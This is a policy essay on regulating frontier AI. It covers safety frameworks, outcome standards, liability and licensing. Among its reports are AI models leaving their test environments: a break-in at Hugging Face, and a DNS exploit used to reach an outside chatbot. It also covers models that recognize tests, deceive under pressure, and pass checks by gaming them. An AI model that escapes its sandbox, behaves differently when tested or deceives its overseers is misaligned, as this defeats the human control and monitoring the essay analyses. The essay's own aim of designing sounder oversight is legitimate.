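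Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted something like this in July 2024. They wrote that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", because the investors and suppliers who pay for large training runs will not tolerate commitments that reduce their returns. GovAI viewed the change more favorably, because it thought it was better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it wouldn't follow in practice. But it worried that other companies would use the new version as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting the measures Anthropic had added.

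Of the four moves, rewriting is the most open, since everybody can compare the two versions, but it is also the hardest for SB 53 to prevent. Anthropic could drop the pause without changing its Compliance Framework, and even a company that weakens its legally binding framework only has to publish the new version with a justification. SB 53 doesn't distinguish between a change that improves a framework and one that weakens it. Revision is also routine. The changelog in version 3.1 of the policy, dated April 2, 2026, lists five revisions in two and a half years, the last of them 37 days after version 3.0. Frequent revision is good when a company has learned how to measure a risk better, and a law that froze the frameworks would prevent those improvements too.

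### What enforcement has followed

None of these disputes has led to a publicly known fine or court ruling under SB 53. When Nolan asked about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, the California attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In the fall, the California Attorney General's notice of a subpoena to OpenAI (2026) described a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in and, separately, continuing efforts to monitor the AI industry's compliance with California law.

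California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". This resembles an allegation that a company broke its safety framework, but the complaint's caption cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of publicly disclosing only 27 losses of control while acknowledging more than 80 to investigators. OpenAI had said in August that it was tightening internet access and adding monitoring. The court has not ruled on the allegations.

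The older laws give a prosecutor an advantage in a case like this. To prove that OpenAI broke its framework, the state would have to show what a hedged document required, but to prove deception it can compare what the company told the public with what it did. Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*, summarizes the unfair-competition claims as covering both misleading statements about safety and the development of highly capable models without safeguards to match. The second of these doesn't depend on any promise. A company can still lower its exposure to the deception claim by saying less in public, much as it can lower its exposure under SB 53 by promising less.

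### Who should decide the minimum

Dean Ball, who with Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead of models, thinks SB 53's lack of prescribed content is arguably a strength. In Gallagher's summary, Ball thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should lead instead of technocrats. Gallagher agrees that policymakers shouldn't write the technical standards, but concludes from the disputes over frameworks that the companies subject to the standards shouldn't write them either.

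Gallagher's model is financial accounting. In the United States, an expert nonprofit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the accounting rules that public companies must follow, and a federal regulator supervises it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a version for AI in which the government sets the outcomes and licenses competing private bodies to work out the technical methods. Gallagher argues that independent audits would achieve little without some kind of outside standards, because an auditor who checked Anthropic against its own Compliance Framework would probably find that it had passed.

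Europe's experience partly supports both sides. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* describes how the EU's AI Act left the detailed rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to independent standards bodies. The bodies missed their August 2025 deadline, and the European Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act to 2027 and 2028. The delay supports Ball's doubts about how quickly outsiders can write technical standards. But in the meantime companies have been using their own definitions of compliance, and Just Security expects courts and regulators to rely on those definitions when the first cases arrive. Outside standards can also become outdated. US guidelines on testing for bias in hiring date from 1978, when employers used pencil-and-paper tests, and they fit AI tools poorly.

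Accounting is also easier to standardize than AI safety, because accountants already agree on most of what they count. If a legislature had set a test for long-range autonomy in 2025, it might well have chosen the kind of stand-in that OpenAI used for GPT-5.3-Codex. Ball's argument is therefore strong for test methods and capability thresholds, where a premature standard could give companies an official number to design around.

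His argument is weaker for requirements that need little technical knowledge. Just Security suggests asking whether a rule lets a regulator judge a company against something other than the company's own choices. A legislature could partly meet that test without settling any scientific question. It could require companies to name a safeguard for each risk tier in their frameworks and to publish the tier they assign to every new model. It could also make clarifications apply only to later releases, and have courts interpret ambiguous promises against the company that wrote them. Under such rules, OpenAI could still have decided what counts as long-range autonomy, but it would have had to write that condition into its framework before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex.

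In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks. By October, companies were beginning to adopt a new self-regulatory safety framework laid out by President Trump, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

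## Outcome standards measured by tests or by harm

An outcome standard, such as a limit on car exhaust emissions, avoids the main weakness of self-written frameworks because a company can't meet it by choosing vague words. Scholars of regulation have long recommended outcome standards over rules that prescribe a method, because companies usually know the cheapest way to get a result and have a reason to invent cheaper ways. But *The Law of the Test* (2017), by Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash, found that scholars had hardly examined how well outcome standards worked in practice.

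Someone still has to establish whether the company achieved the result. A regulator can run a test, but then the company only needs to pass the test. Or the law can make the company pay after it causes harm, which may be too late. The regulator must also decide how good a result to require, and under some conditions a low minimum leaves a product less safe than no minimum.

### Engines programmed for the laboratory

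US law limits the nitrogen oxides that a car may emit. Regulators measured them in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect the test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. For nearly seven years, the software ran the emission controls fully during tests and relaxed them on the road. There the cars emitted more than 40 times the permitted amount, as Coglianese and Nash recount in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*. After the scandal broke in 2015, Volkswagen's chief executive resigned and the company faced a $14.7 billion judgment.

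The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had dealt with a case much like Volkswagen's in the 1990s. Makers of heavy truck engines had to pass a laboratory test that averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque, according to Coglianese and Nash's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* in The Regulatory Review. The engines passed, but after some time on the road their onboard computers allegedly changed the fuel mix to improve performance. Coglianese and Nash put the excess pollution at more than a million tons and cite an estimate that it matched the effect of 65 million additional cars a year. The pollution may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths. The EPA sued in 1998, and the manufacturers agreed to pay $83 million, the agency's largest enforcement settlement at that time. Coglianese and Nash think that after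 this experience the EPA could readily have anticipated Volkswagen's deception.

Strictly speaking, Volkswagen broke the letter of the law, because federal law also bans "defeat devices", which weaken emission controls outside the test. The company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017. Without the ban on defeat devices, Volkswagen could have argued that a car that passed the test was legal. The outcome standard therefore depended on a second rule, of a different type, to protect the test.

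### xAI's honesty threshold

In August 2025, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* set an outcome standard by making "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" a criterion for deploying its models. MASK is a public benchmark of 1,000 questions that measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. A tester puts the model in a situation where lying would be useful, for instance by telling it to promote a drug and then asking whether the drug failed a trial. The tester also asks about the same fact in a neutral setting to find out what the model believes, then compares the answers. Few companies' frameworks contain a number like this, and most rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable".

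Six days later, xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent for a new model, Grok Code Fast 1. The *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) doesn't mention the threshold. It explains that xAI designed the model for coding and didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the results "do not currently pose serious concerns".

This argument has some merit. The model was weaker than Grok 4, xAI's main model at the time, on every dangerous capability xAI measured, so it could presumably do less damage by lying. xAI also suspected that the score partly reflected its safety training, which taught the model to answer any request that showed no clear intent to do something prohibited. But the sentence that set the threshold referred to "system deployment" in general, and xAI acknowledged that customers could use the coding model for ordinary chat. Gallagher argues that the risk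 of losing control is, if anything, greater with agents that carry out tasks. If xAI thought the benchmark was unsuitable for coding models, it could have written that into the framework six days earlier.

xAI's later models scored below the threshold in at least one mode, though the conditions of the test kept changing:

| Model | Date of model card | Test conditions | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|---|
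| Grok 4 | August 2025 | Instruction to be honest included | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | Same test as Grok 4 | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | With reasoning / without | 47% / 63% |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | The same, with an added instruction to be truthful | 21% / 54% |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | With reasoning / without | 49% / 46% |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | Modified version of MASK, single-agent mode | 27% |
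| Grok 4.5 / Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | New grading that excludes obvious role-play | 0.67% / 1.90% |

Grok 4 Fast passed or failed depending on its settings. Customers could turn off its reasoning to get faster answers, and in that mode it was above the threshold with or without the added instruction to avoid deception. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that the model's deployed instructions did not explicitly tell it to avoid deception. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that Grok 4's score of 43 percent came from a test that included such an instruction. If a threshold doesn't specify the settings, the developer can choose the ones that give a better score.

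### What a score of 49 percent shows

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 49 percent on MASK for Grok 4.1 Thinking, the version that reasons before answering. (Gallagher mistakenly calls this an honesty rate.) The result met the threshold as written, although it was higher than the 43 percent for the model's predecessor, Grok 4. MASK deliberately puts models under pressure to lie, so the result doesn't mean that the model lies in half of its ordinary conversations.

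A result this close to the threshold is also uncertain. If the 1,000 questions are a random sample of the situations that matter, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 46 to 52 percent.

The way xAI counts lies leaves another gap. It records a lie only if the model has consistent beliefs about a question and explicitly contradicts them. Suppose a model has consistent beliefs on 800 of the 1,000 questions and contradicts them on 490. It scores 49 percent, although it lied on 61 percent of the questions where it had consistent beliefs. A developer could therefore lower the score by making the model's beliefs less consistent, without making the model more honest.

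Critics also doubt that the benchmark measures the right thing. According to the LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". That may be slightly overstated, since a model that readily deceives people would be harder to supervise. But the deception that could end in a loss of control is a model deceiving its developer in pursuit of its own goals, which is a different problem from a model misleading a customer under pressure from its instructions.

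A model may also behave better because it recognizes a test, as xAI warned in its framework. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the model voiced this awareness at a rate of about 9 percent in automated safety audits, and that it may also have recognized tests without saying so. A ban on defeat devices, such as the software Volkswagen's engineers wrote to detect tests, would be harder to apply to AI because a model may learn to detect tests without anyone intending it.

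The threshold had some legal force for the first six months of 2026, because xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), written to comply with SB 53, kept it. During that period xAI released Grok 4.20, which scored 27 percent when run as a single agent. xAI published no score for the multi-agent version, because the test interferes with the agents' instructions. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), effective June 30, dropped the threshold. Release decisions now reflect "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", which outsiders will find much harder to check.

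In August xAI also changed the grading. According to its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), an answer no longer counts as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This correction is sensible, because playing a role isn't lying. But unless xAI regrades the old models too, nobody can tell how much of the drop from 49 percent to less than 2 percent came from better models and how much from the new grading. If much of the earlier "dishonesty" was role-play, the original threshold applied partly to harmless behavior.

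### Tests that are harder to prepare for

Teachers can raise scores by drilling pupils on likely exam questions without teaching them much else. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* uses the phrase "teaching to the test" for companies that satisfy a performance standard without serving its purpose. The usual remedy is to keep the questions secret and change them. A regulator could publish the subject, the settings and the grading method, then draw 1,000 questions for each test from a private pool of 10,000. A developer that kept every question from one test would have only a tenth of the pool.

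Changing the test means that scores from different years are no longer comparable. A regulator can reduce this problem by grading a few models under both versions. It matters more that the company being tested doesn't decide when the test changes. xAI may have been right about role-play, but a company that grades itself will notice flaws in the test that lower its score sooner than flaws that raise it.

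Volkswagen's software recognized laboratory conditions, so secret questions would not have been enough to catch it. Researchers at West Virginia University caught the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable instruments, and published it in 2014. The European Union has required road tests for new car models since 2017. The equivalent for AI would be to check a sample of what a model does for its customers. That could work well for common failures such as lying, although most conversations are private. xAI points out that this privacy limits what outsiders can report, but cites Grok's public replies on the social network X as a form of scrutiny.

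Sampling helps much less with rare disasters. If inspectors examine a million uses of a model and find no disaster, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about three in a million. With a billion uses a year, that would still allow about 3,000 disasters a year.

### Making developers pay for harm

Liability removes the need for a test. If a company must pay for whatever damage it causes, it has a reason to prevent even harms that no regulator thought of, and software that recognizes a laboratory won't help it avoid paying. This works reasonably well for accidents frequent enough for companies to learn from them and for courts to develop settled practice. Extending the earlier cost example can illustrate three reasons why rare disasters are harder.

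In that example, real safety work cost a developer $38 million a year more than paper compliance and cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. Leave aside lost business and suppose that the developer's only loss from an accident is what it pays the victims. The yearly saving from real safety work is then:

```
full payment, certain and immediate:     0.8% × $10 billion               = $80 million
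victims prove the cause half the time:   0.8% × $10 billion × 0.5         = $40 million
and the company pays 8 years later:      0.8% × $10 billion × 0.5 × 0.68  = $27 million
and it has only $3 billion to lose:      0.8% × $3 billion × 0.5 × 0.68   = $8 million
```

The factor of 0.68 is what a dollar due in eight years is worth today at 5 percent interest. Safety work pays for itself in the first two lines but not in the last two.

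It is difficult to prove that a model caused harm, because a harmful act may involve several models, a human criminal and information that was available elsewhere. If a terrorist consulted three chatbots, the victims would have to show which one enabled the attack. Delay also weakens liability, because managers and investors may have left the company by the time a court rules. Delay can even mean that nobody is left to compensate the victims. The asbestos manufacturer Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of claims for diseases that take decades to appear.

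Liability works least well for the worst disasters, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Economists call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay for the damage it might do. A company worth $3 billion loses the same amount in a $3 billion accident as in a $3 trillion one, so liability gives it no additional reason to prevent the larger accident. It could reduce its potential losses further by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets, unless courts disregard the separation.

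Compulsory insurance is the standard answer. In the example, an insurer covering the full $10 billion would have to charge a careless developer at least $100 million a year and a careful one at least $20 million. This restores the full $80 million incentive to be careful and makes the cost of carelessness immediate. The United States uses a version of this for nuclear power. Each plant's operator must carry about $500 million of insurance, and if an accident causes more damage than that, all operators contribute to a pool of roughly $16 billion. Even there, the law caps the industry's liability at about the size of the pool.

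Insurance rewards safety work only if the insurer can tell careful developers from careless ones and charge the careful ones less. To do that it needs tests, audits and documents, all of which a developer can game. Because the insurer has its own money at stake, it has a stronger motive than a company grading itself to check whether the paperwork is accurate. But it has little data on disasters that have never happened, and it too can go bankrupt.

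The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed another repair, which is to charge extra damages for small accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. If 100 such near misses are likely for every $10 billion disaster, a court could add $100 million to the damages for each near miss. The developer would then pay for the risk in installments, while it still had the money. The proposal's weakness is that a court would have to estimate the number of near misses per disaster from very little evidence.

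Members of Congress are considering a draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the publication Transformer. The July break-in at Hugging Face fits this description, because OpenAI didn't intend it and the victim was an outsider. A developer could not escape such a rule by showing that it never meant the model to act that way. The rule wouldn't help if the developer had too few assets to pay for the damage, or if the damage were too widespread for anyone to compensate. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

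### Bans that name the disaster

A legislature could go further and ban the outcome itself, for example by making it a crime to build an AI system that escapes human control. This rule fits the law's purpose best, because it forbids the event lawmakers fear and leaves no proxy to exploit. But until a system escapes, its developer can sincerely maintain that it won't, and a prosecutor has no violation to charge. If the system is powerful, a conviction after it escapes may be useless.

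The law often punishes people for creating a risk, even if no harm follows. Police can arrest a drunk driver before a crash because a breath test estimates blood alcohol, and decades of crash records link blood alcohol to danger. An equivalent ban for AI might forbid systems that can copy themselves to other computers or evade their monitors. Officials would need tests for those abilities, but they would have far less evidence about which results indicate danger, and developers could prepare for the tests. Officials could instead require developers to prove beforehand that their systems will stay under control, but that would no longer be an outcome standard.

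The objection is weaker for outcomes that can happen on a small scale first. OpenAI's models left their test environment in July, and the damage was limited. A ban on letting a model escape would have given prosecutors a case before a catastrophe happened. That would make the ban worth having, though it offers no protection if the first serious escape is catastrophic.

### When a low minimum makes a product less safe

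Even with a sound test and prompt enforcement, a regulator can set the minimum too low. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a very low minimum could do damage.

Their model has two types of company. A general-purpose developer builds an AI model, and a specialist, such as a hospital software firm, adapts it and sells the finished product. Each can invest in performance and in safety, and the specialist builds on the levels the developer reached. They share the revenue in fixed proportions. Before either invests, the regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer's model, the specialist's product or both. The developer then invests first, knowing how the specialist will respond.

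A simplified version with only safety shows the mechanism. Suppose that each point of safety brings in $1 million, which the two companies split equally, and that adding *x* points costs a company (*x*²/100) million dollars. Each company gains $0.5 million from every point it adds, but after 25 points, adding another costs more than that. Without regulation, each company therefore adds 25 points, giving the product a total of 50.

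Now suppose the regulator requires the finished product to have at least 40 points, which is less than the market was already delivering. The developer can then add nothing and leave the specialist to reach 40 alone, which the specialist does because it still makes a small profit. Before the rule, the specialist would have stopped at 25, so adding nothing would have been a bad plan for the developer.

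| Minimum safety required | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | $18.75 million | $18.75 million |
| 40 for the finished product | 0 | 40 | 40 | $20 million | $4 million |
| 30 for the developer's model and 60 for the finished product | 30 | 30 | 60 | $21 million | $21 million |

The last row shows the remedy Laufer and colleagues suggest, which is to set adequate minimums for both companies. Both earn more than they would without regulation, because each can invest knowing that the other must do some of the work too.

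For the quadratic costs used here, Laufer and colleagues prove that backfiring is possible whenever both companies would invest in both performance and safety without regulation. It happens only if the minimum is no higher than the level the market would have reached anyway, and never if the regulator targets only the developer. They also simulated 105,651 combinations of minimums for one version of the game and found some that backfired and others that benefited both companies. They did not test the theory on data from real companies.

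The model treats safety as a single number that a regulator can enforce with strict penalties. It also assumes that the specialist never makes the product less safe, although Laufer and colleagues note that adapting an AI model can degrade its safeguards. Its most important assumption is that the market rewards safety. A hospital will pay for software that makes fewer mistakes, so a weak rule on medical software could displace safety work the developer would otherwise have done. Few customers will pay extra to protect strangers from a pandemic. If the market provides almost no safety of that kind, a low minimum has almost nothing to displace. The warning therefore applies more to rules for companies that adapt AI to particular uses than to the state laws on catastrophic risk, which impose duties on the developer.

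To set a useful minimum, a regulator has to know roughly what companies would do without one. If the minimum is too low, the rule may backfire, and if it is too high, companies may abandon a useful product. The regulator could instead require each new model to be at least as safe as the last. xAI's threshold was 50 percent when Grok 4 already scored 43, where lower is better, so Grok 4.1 could score 49 and still pass. A rule against getting worse would have stopped it. But such a rule gives companies a reason not to do too well if they expect this year's result to become next year's minimum. For car emissions, governments have often handled this problem by announcing stricter limits years in advance, regardless of what any one manufacturer achieves. An AI regulator could do the same only if its test still measured something important when the later limits took effect, and xAI's test changed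 twice in a year.

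## Regimes in which the developer must prove safety first

A law that punishes a developer after an accident may come too late if nobody can undo the damage. Under a burden-of-proof regime, the developer must convince a reviewer that a powerful model is safe before training or releasing it. Governments have long treated new medicines, airliners and nuclear power stations this way.

The procedure has four steps:

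1. The law makes "no" the default. A developer that goes ahead without permission breaks the law even if nothing goes wrong.
2. The developer applies for permission and pays for the evidence.
3. A reviewer examines the evidence, asks for more if necessary, and compares it with a standard.
4. If an important question is still open at the end, the reviewer refuses.

When test results are inconclusive, the same model with the same data can be allowed or forbidden depending on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the standard allows a model to try to leave its test environment in at most one task in 1,000, and testers have watched it do 500 tasks without a single attempt. At 95 percent confidence, they still can't rule out a true rate of six in 1,000. If the law permits the model until a regulator proves it dangerous, the model stays in use because the regulator has no evidence of a failure.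 If the developer must first prove the model safe, it stays forbidden until it has completed about 3,000 tasks without an attempt.

Requiring developers to prove safety first also removes the benefit of not knowing the risks. Under California's SB 53, a developer that never assesses the risks of internal use has no assessment to send the state. An applicant that never tests its model, however, has no evidence to submit and cannot show that the model is safe. Vague wording also gives a reviewer a reason to refuse the application, although it protects a company that writes its own framework.

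A company may still care more about getting the permit than about safety, and it decides what goes into the application. Older regimes that put the burden of proof on the applicant show how applicants and reviewers tend to behave.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

In several industries, companies apply for approval by submitting a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore installations after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. An offshore operator can't run an installation until the regulator has accepted its safety case.

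A safety case for training an AI model on hacking tasks might look like this:

- **Claim:** the model can't reach the internet during training.
- **Argument:** to get out, it would have to break through a sandbox (software that restricts what it can touch), then a virtual machine, then a network boundary, and a monitor would stop the job if it did.
- **Evidence:** configuration records, the results of attempts to break each barrier, and timed drills of the shutdown.

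The barriers in this example are the ones OpenAI now uses in research, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

When the developer sets out its safety argument, a reviewer can challenge the reasoning that connects the evidence to the conclusion. Suppose a system has three barriers, each with a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is one in a million. But if there is also a one-in-1,000 chance that a single configuration mistake opens all three, the overall risk is about one in 1,000, a thousand times higher. A reviewer who only checked the evidence for each barrier separately would miss this shared risk.

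OpenAI's models have twice reached the internet by a route its engineers had missed. Before the July break-in at Hugging Face, they wrote files to an internal service that supplied software components, using it first as a message board and then as a route to the internet. On September 20, an agent working on a search task exploited a flaw in the settings for DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. A safety case claiming that the network was closed would have been false both times. A reviewer should therefore ask for evidence supporting the claim and evidence that capable people or models have tried to refute it.

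### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in midair. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before, with the defense company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

The Nimrod Review, published in October 2009, gives the findings of an official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, not those of a court. He concluded that fuel had probably escaped and ignited on a hot air duct, a danger that had been in the design for decades. The safety case was the best chance to find this danger, but although it covered the compartment, it badly underrated the risk. BAE had left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified" when it handed the work over, and the Review found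 that BAE had given its customer the impression that the job was complete. In Haddon-Cave's view, QinetiQ should not have supported signing off the work.

The Nimrod Review found that most of the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They treated the safety case as a document to finish, and nobody was really trying to find out whether the aircraft might catch fire. Once a reviewer shares the applicant's assumption that a system is safe, the applicant no longer has to prove it in practice. Gaps in the evidence stop counting against the applicant, because both sides believe that further work would only confirm what they already know.

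Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases. He proposed renaming them "risk cases" so that authors would start by looking for danger, and he wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by the people who operate the equipment. A legislature could copy part of this by limiting the length of the main argument and requiring the developer to list every unresolved hazard on its first page. A regulator would then find it hard to approve an application without noticing that 70 percent of its hazards were open or unclassified.

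AI developers have less excuse for assuming that a system is safe, because a new model has no 30-year record. But they can still make a similar argument from a shorter record, that the previous model caused no disaster.

### Approval by resemblance

Since 1976, American law has required makers of the riskiest medical devices to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that the devices are safe and effective. But under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer can instead show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, usually without a clinical trial.

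Most applicants take the 510(k) route. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA cleared 90 percent of the 13,199 applications under 510(k) for low-risk and moderate-risk devices between 2003 and 2007. In the same years, the FDA reviewed 217 original applications for full approval and granted 78 percent. The Supreme Court noted in 1996 that a full review took the FDA about 1,200 hours on average and a 510(k) review about 20.

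But each device in a long chain can closely resemble the one before it while the newest is quite unlike the oldest. In 2005 the FDA cleared a metal-on-metal artificial hip made by DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. DePuy recalled it in 2010 after data showed that about 13 percent of patients needed another operation within five years. In a 2013 New England Journal of Medicine article, Brent Ardaugh and colleagues traced the hip back through 95 earlier devices spanning more than five decades.

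Diana Zuckerman and colleagues examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA considered potentially life-threatening, and found that 71 percent of the devices had come through 510(k). This shows that devices capable of killing people were getting the shorter review, though not that a typical 510(k) device is more dangerous than one with full approval, since far more devices take the 510(k) route. The Institute of Medicine recommended replacing the process in 2011, but the FDA wanted to keep and improve it, partly because requiring full trials for every modest change would delay useful devices.

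AI developers already defend new systems by pointing to their resemblance to tested ones, as Google did when it first defended its Deep Think update by citing existing tests of Gemini 3 Pro. Under a licensing law, the same argument could keep an upgrade out of review altogether. In aviation, Boeing similarly obtained approval for the 737 MAX by amending a certificate from 1967. It later admitted in an agreement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived regulators about new flight-control software. Two crashes involving that software killed 346 people.

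A law can limit the chain of comparisons by making the developer compare every new model with one fixed reference that has passed a full review, and by requiring another full review after a set time. Small improvements are then counted together, however the developer divides them into updates. Someone still has to choose which features to compare, because two models may have the same size and similar test scores while only one can escape a sandbox.

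### Shopping for an evaluator

If applicants choose who tests their models, they can look for a tester who will pass them. Suppose an honest evaluator wrongly passes an unsafe model 10 percent of the time. If evaluators' errors are independent, a developer with an unsafe model that hires five of them and submits only the best report has a 41 percent chance of getting a pass (1 − 0.9^5). A reviewer can prevent this by assigning the evaluator, or by making developers register each evaluation before it starts and submit every result.

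The emerging arrangements leave much of the choice to developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. OpenAI had already begun a pilot with four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes, which is more than the law requires. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, went further. It had a federal official license the verification organizations and, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, asked the GAO to report every year on whether auditors remained independent of the industry.

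### How two failing models can pass together

Even with an honest evaluator, a company may be able to turn products that fail into one that passes. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues proved a theorem about when a regulator can prevent this in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026).

In their model a regulator can't look inside the AI system and sees only test results. The provider pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a license from a menu. The license determines how much it can earn, depending on how the tests come out:

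```
P       how often the provider's service produces each possible test result
C       the entry fee
π(z)    what the license lets the provider earn if the result is z (from 0 to a cap R)

deter every failing provider:   expected π under P ≤ C, for every license
keep every passing provider:    expected π under P > C, for at least one license
```

Suppose a provider pays a $15 million fee to take a test and earns a license worth $250 million if it passes. A noncompliant provider won't apply if its chance of passing is 6 percent (15/250) or less, because it can't expect to make a profit. A provider with an 80 percent chance of passing expects $200 million from the license, so it applies. The test starts by assuming that the applicant doesn't comply, so the provider bears the burden of proof, and the fee and the license's value affect who applies.

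The theorem is that a menu can deter every failing provider and keep every passing one if and only if the set of failing distributions *P* is closed and convex, which makes it a credal set. "Convex" means that any random mixture of two failing services also fails. "Closed" roughly means that the borderline counts as failing, so a rule that requires more than 75 percent fails a service at exactly 75.

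The reason for convexity takes one line. If a provider uses the service with distribution *P* a fraction *λ* of the time and the one with distribution *Q* otherwise, its expected earnings are the weighted average:

```
expected π under the mixture = λ × (expected π under P) + (1 − λ) × (expected π under Q)
```

If neither *P* nor *Q* can recover the fee under any license, no mixture of them can either, so no menu can implement a rule that counts the mixture as passing. Conversely, if the failing set is closed and convex, a flat boundary separates it from any passing service, and the regulator can build a license that pays well only on the passing side.

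A medical example shows how an ordinary rule breaks the condition. Software that reads scans must be more than 75 percent accurate for men and more than 75 percent accurate for women. Model A scores 95 for men and 65 for women, and Model B scores 65 and 95, so both fail. A company now puts both behind one service and flips a coin for each scan:

| Service | Men | Women | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
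| Model A | 95% | 65% | Fails |
| Model B | 65% | 95% | Fails |
| A or B at random | 80% | 80% | Passes |

The company has improved neither model. The regulator also can't solve this by adjusting the licenses. Any license generous enough to attract an honest 80/80 service would also be profitable for Model A or Model B on its own, because the average of the two can't exceed the fee unless at least one of them does.

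If each patient has one scan, the mixture really does give men and women the right answer 80 percent of the time. It does more harm when users can try again. Suppose the percentages are how often a chatbot refuses two kinds of dangerous request, hacking and weapons, and each model always gives the same answer to the same request. A single 80/80 model complies with 20 percent of hacking requests, however often somebody asks. The mixture eventually complies with at least 35 percent, because a persistent user will reach Model B. A test that tries each request once can't distinguish the two services.

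Checklists are especially vulnerable to this. A provider fails a checklist if it fails any one item, so the checklist's failing set is the union of the items' failing sets, and a union of convex sets usually isn't convex. Requiring two tests can therefore let a mixture of failing models pass, even if each test is sound on its own. AI services can already mix models by routing different questions to different ones.

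Singh and colleagues showed the gap in a simulation with three forbidden patterns of results, each slightly uneven in a different way (for example 35, 35 and 30 percent). A provider that picked among them at random produced an even pattern. A regulator that compared this even pattern with each forbidden pattern separately licensed the provider, while one that tested it against all mixtures of the forbidden patterns didn't.

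### What honest providers pay for the repair

The general fix is to forbid the convex hull of the failing set, which means the failing services plus every mixture of them. In the medical example, the most extreme failing scores are 100/75 and 75/100, and every point on the line between them is a mixture of the two. A passing service's two scores must therefore add up to more than 175.

This stops the coin-flipping company, but it also excludes honest ones. A single model that scores 80/80 complied with the original rule but now fails, and equal whole-number scores must reach 88/88 to pass. Half of all pairs of scores above 75 no longer qualify.

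The requirement gets stricter as the checklist grows. For ten criteria with the same 75 percent minimum, a provider's shortfalls from 100 must add up to less than 25 points, so a provider that does equally well on all ten needs more than 97.5 percent on each. A regulator trying to be thorough would end up with a rule almost nobody could satisfy.

Singh and colleagues suggest replacing the requirement with one that already has the right shape, such as a weighted average across groups. Requiring an average above 75 would be immune to mixing but would admit a model that scores 95 for men and 60 for women, even though the checklist was meant to protect the worse-off group. They also tried building a suitable forbidden set directly, using bird photographs whose backgrounds mislead carelessly trained models. A model trained to handle the hard cases earned the maximum of 250, while an ordinary model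 never recovered its fee of 15.

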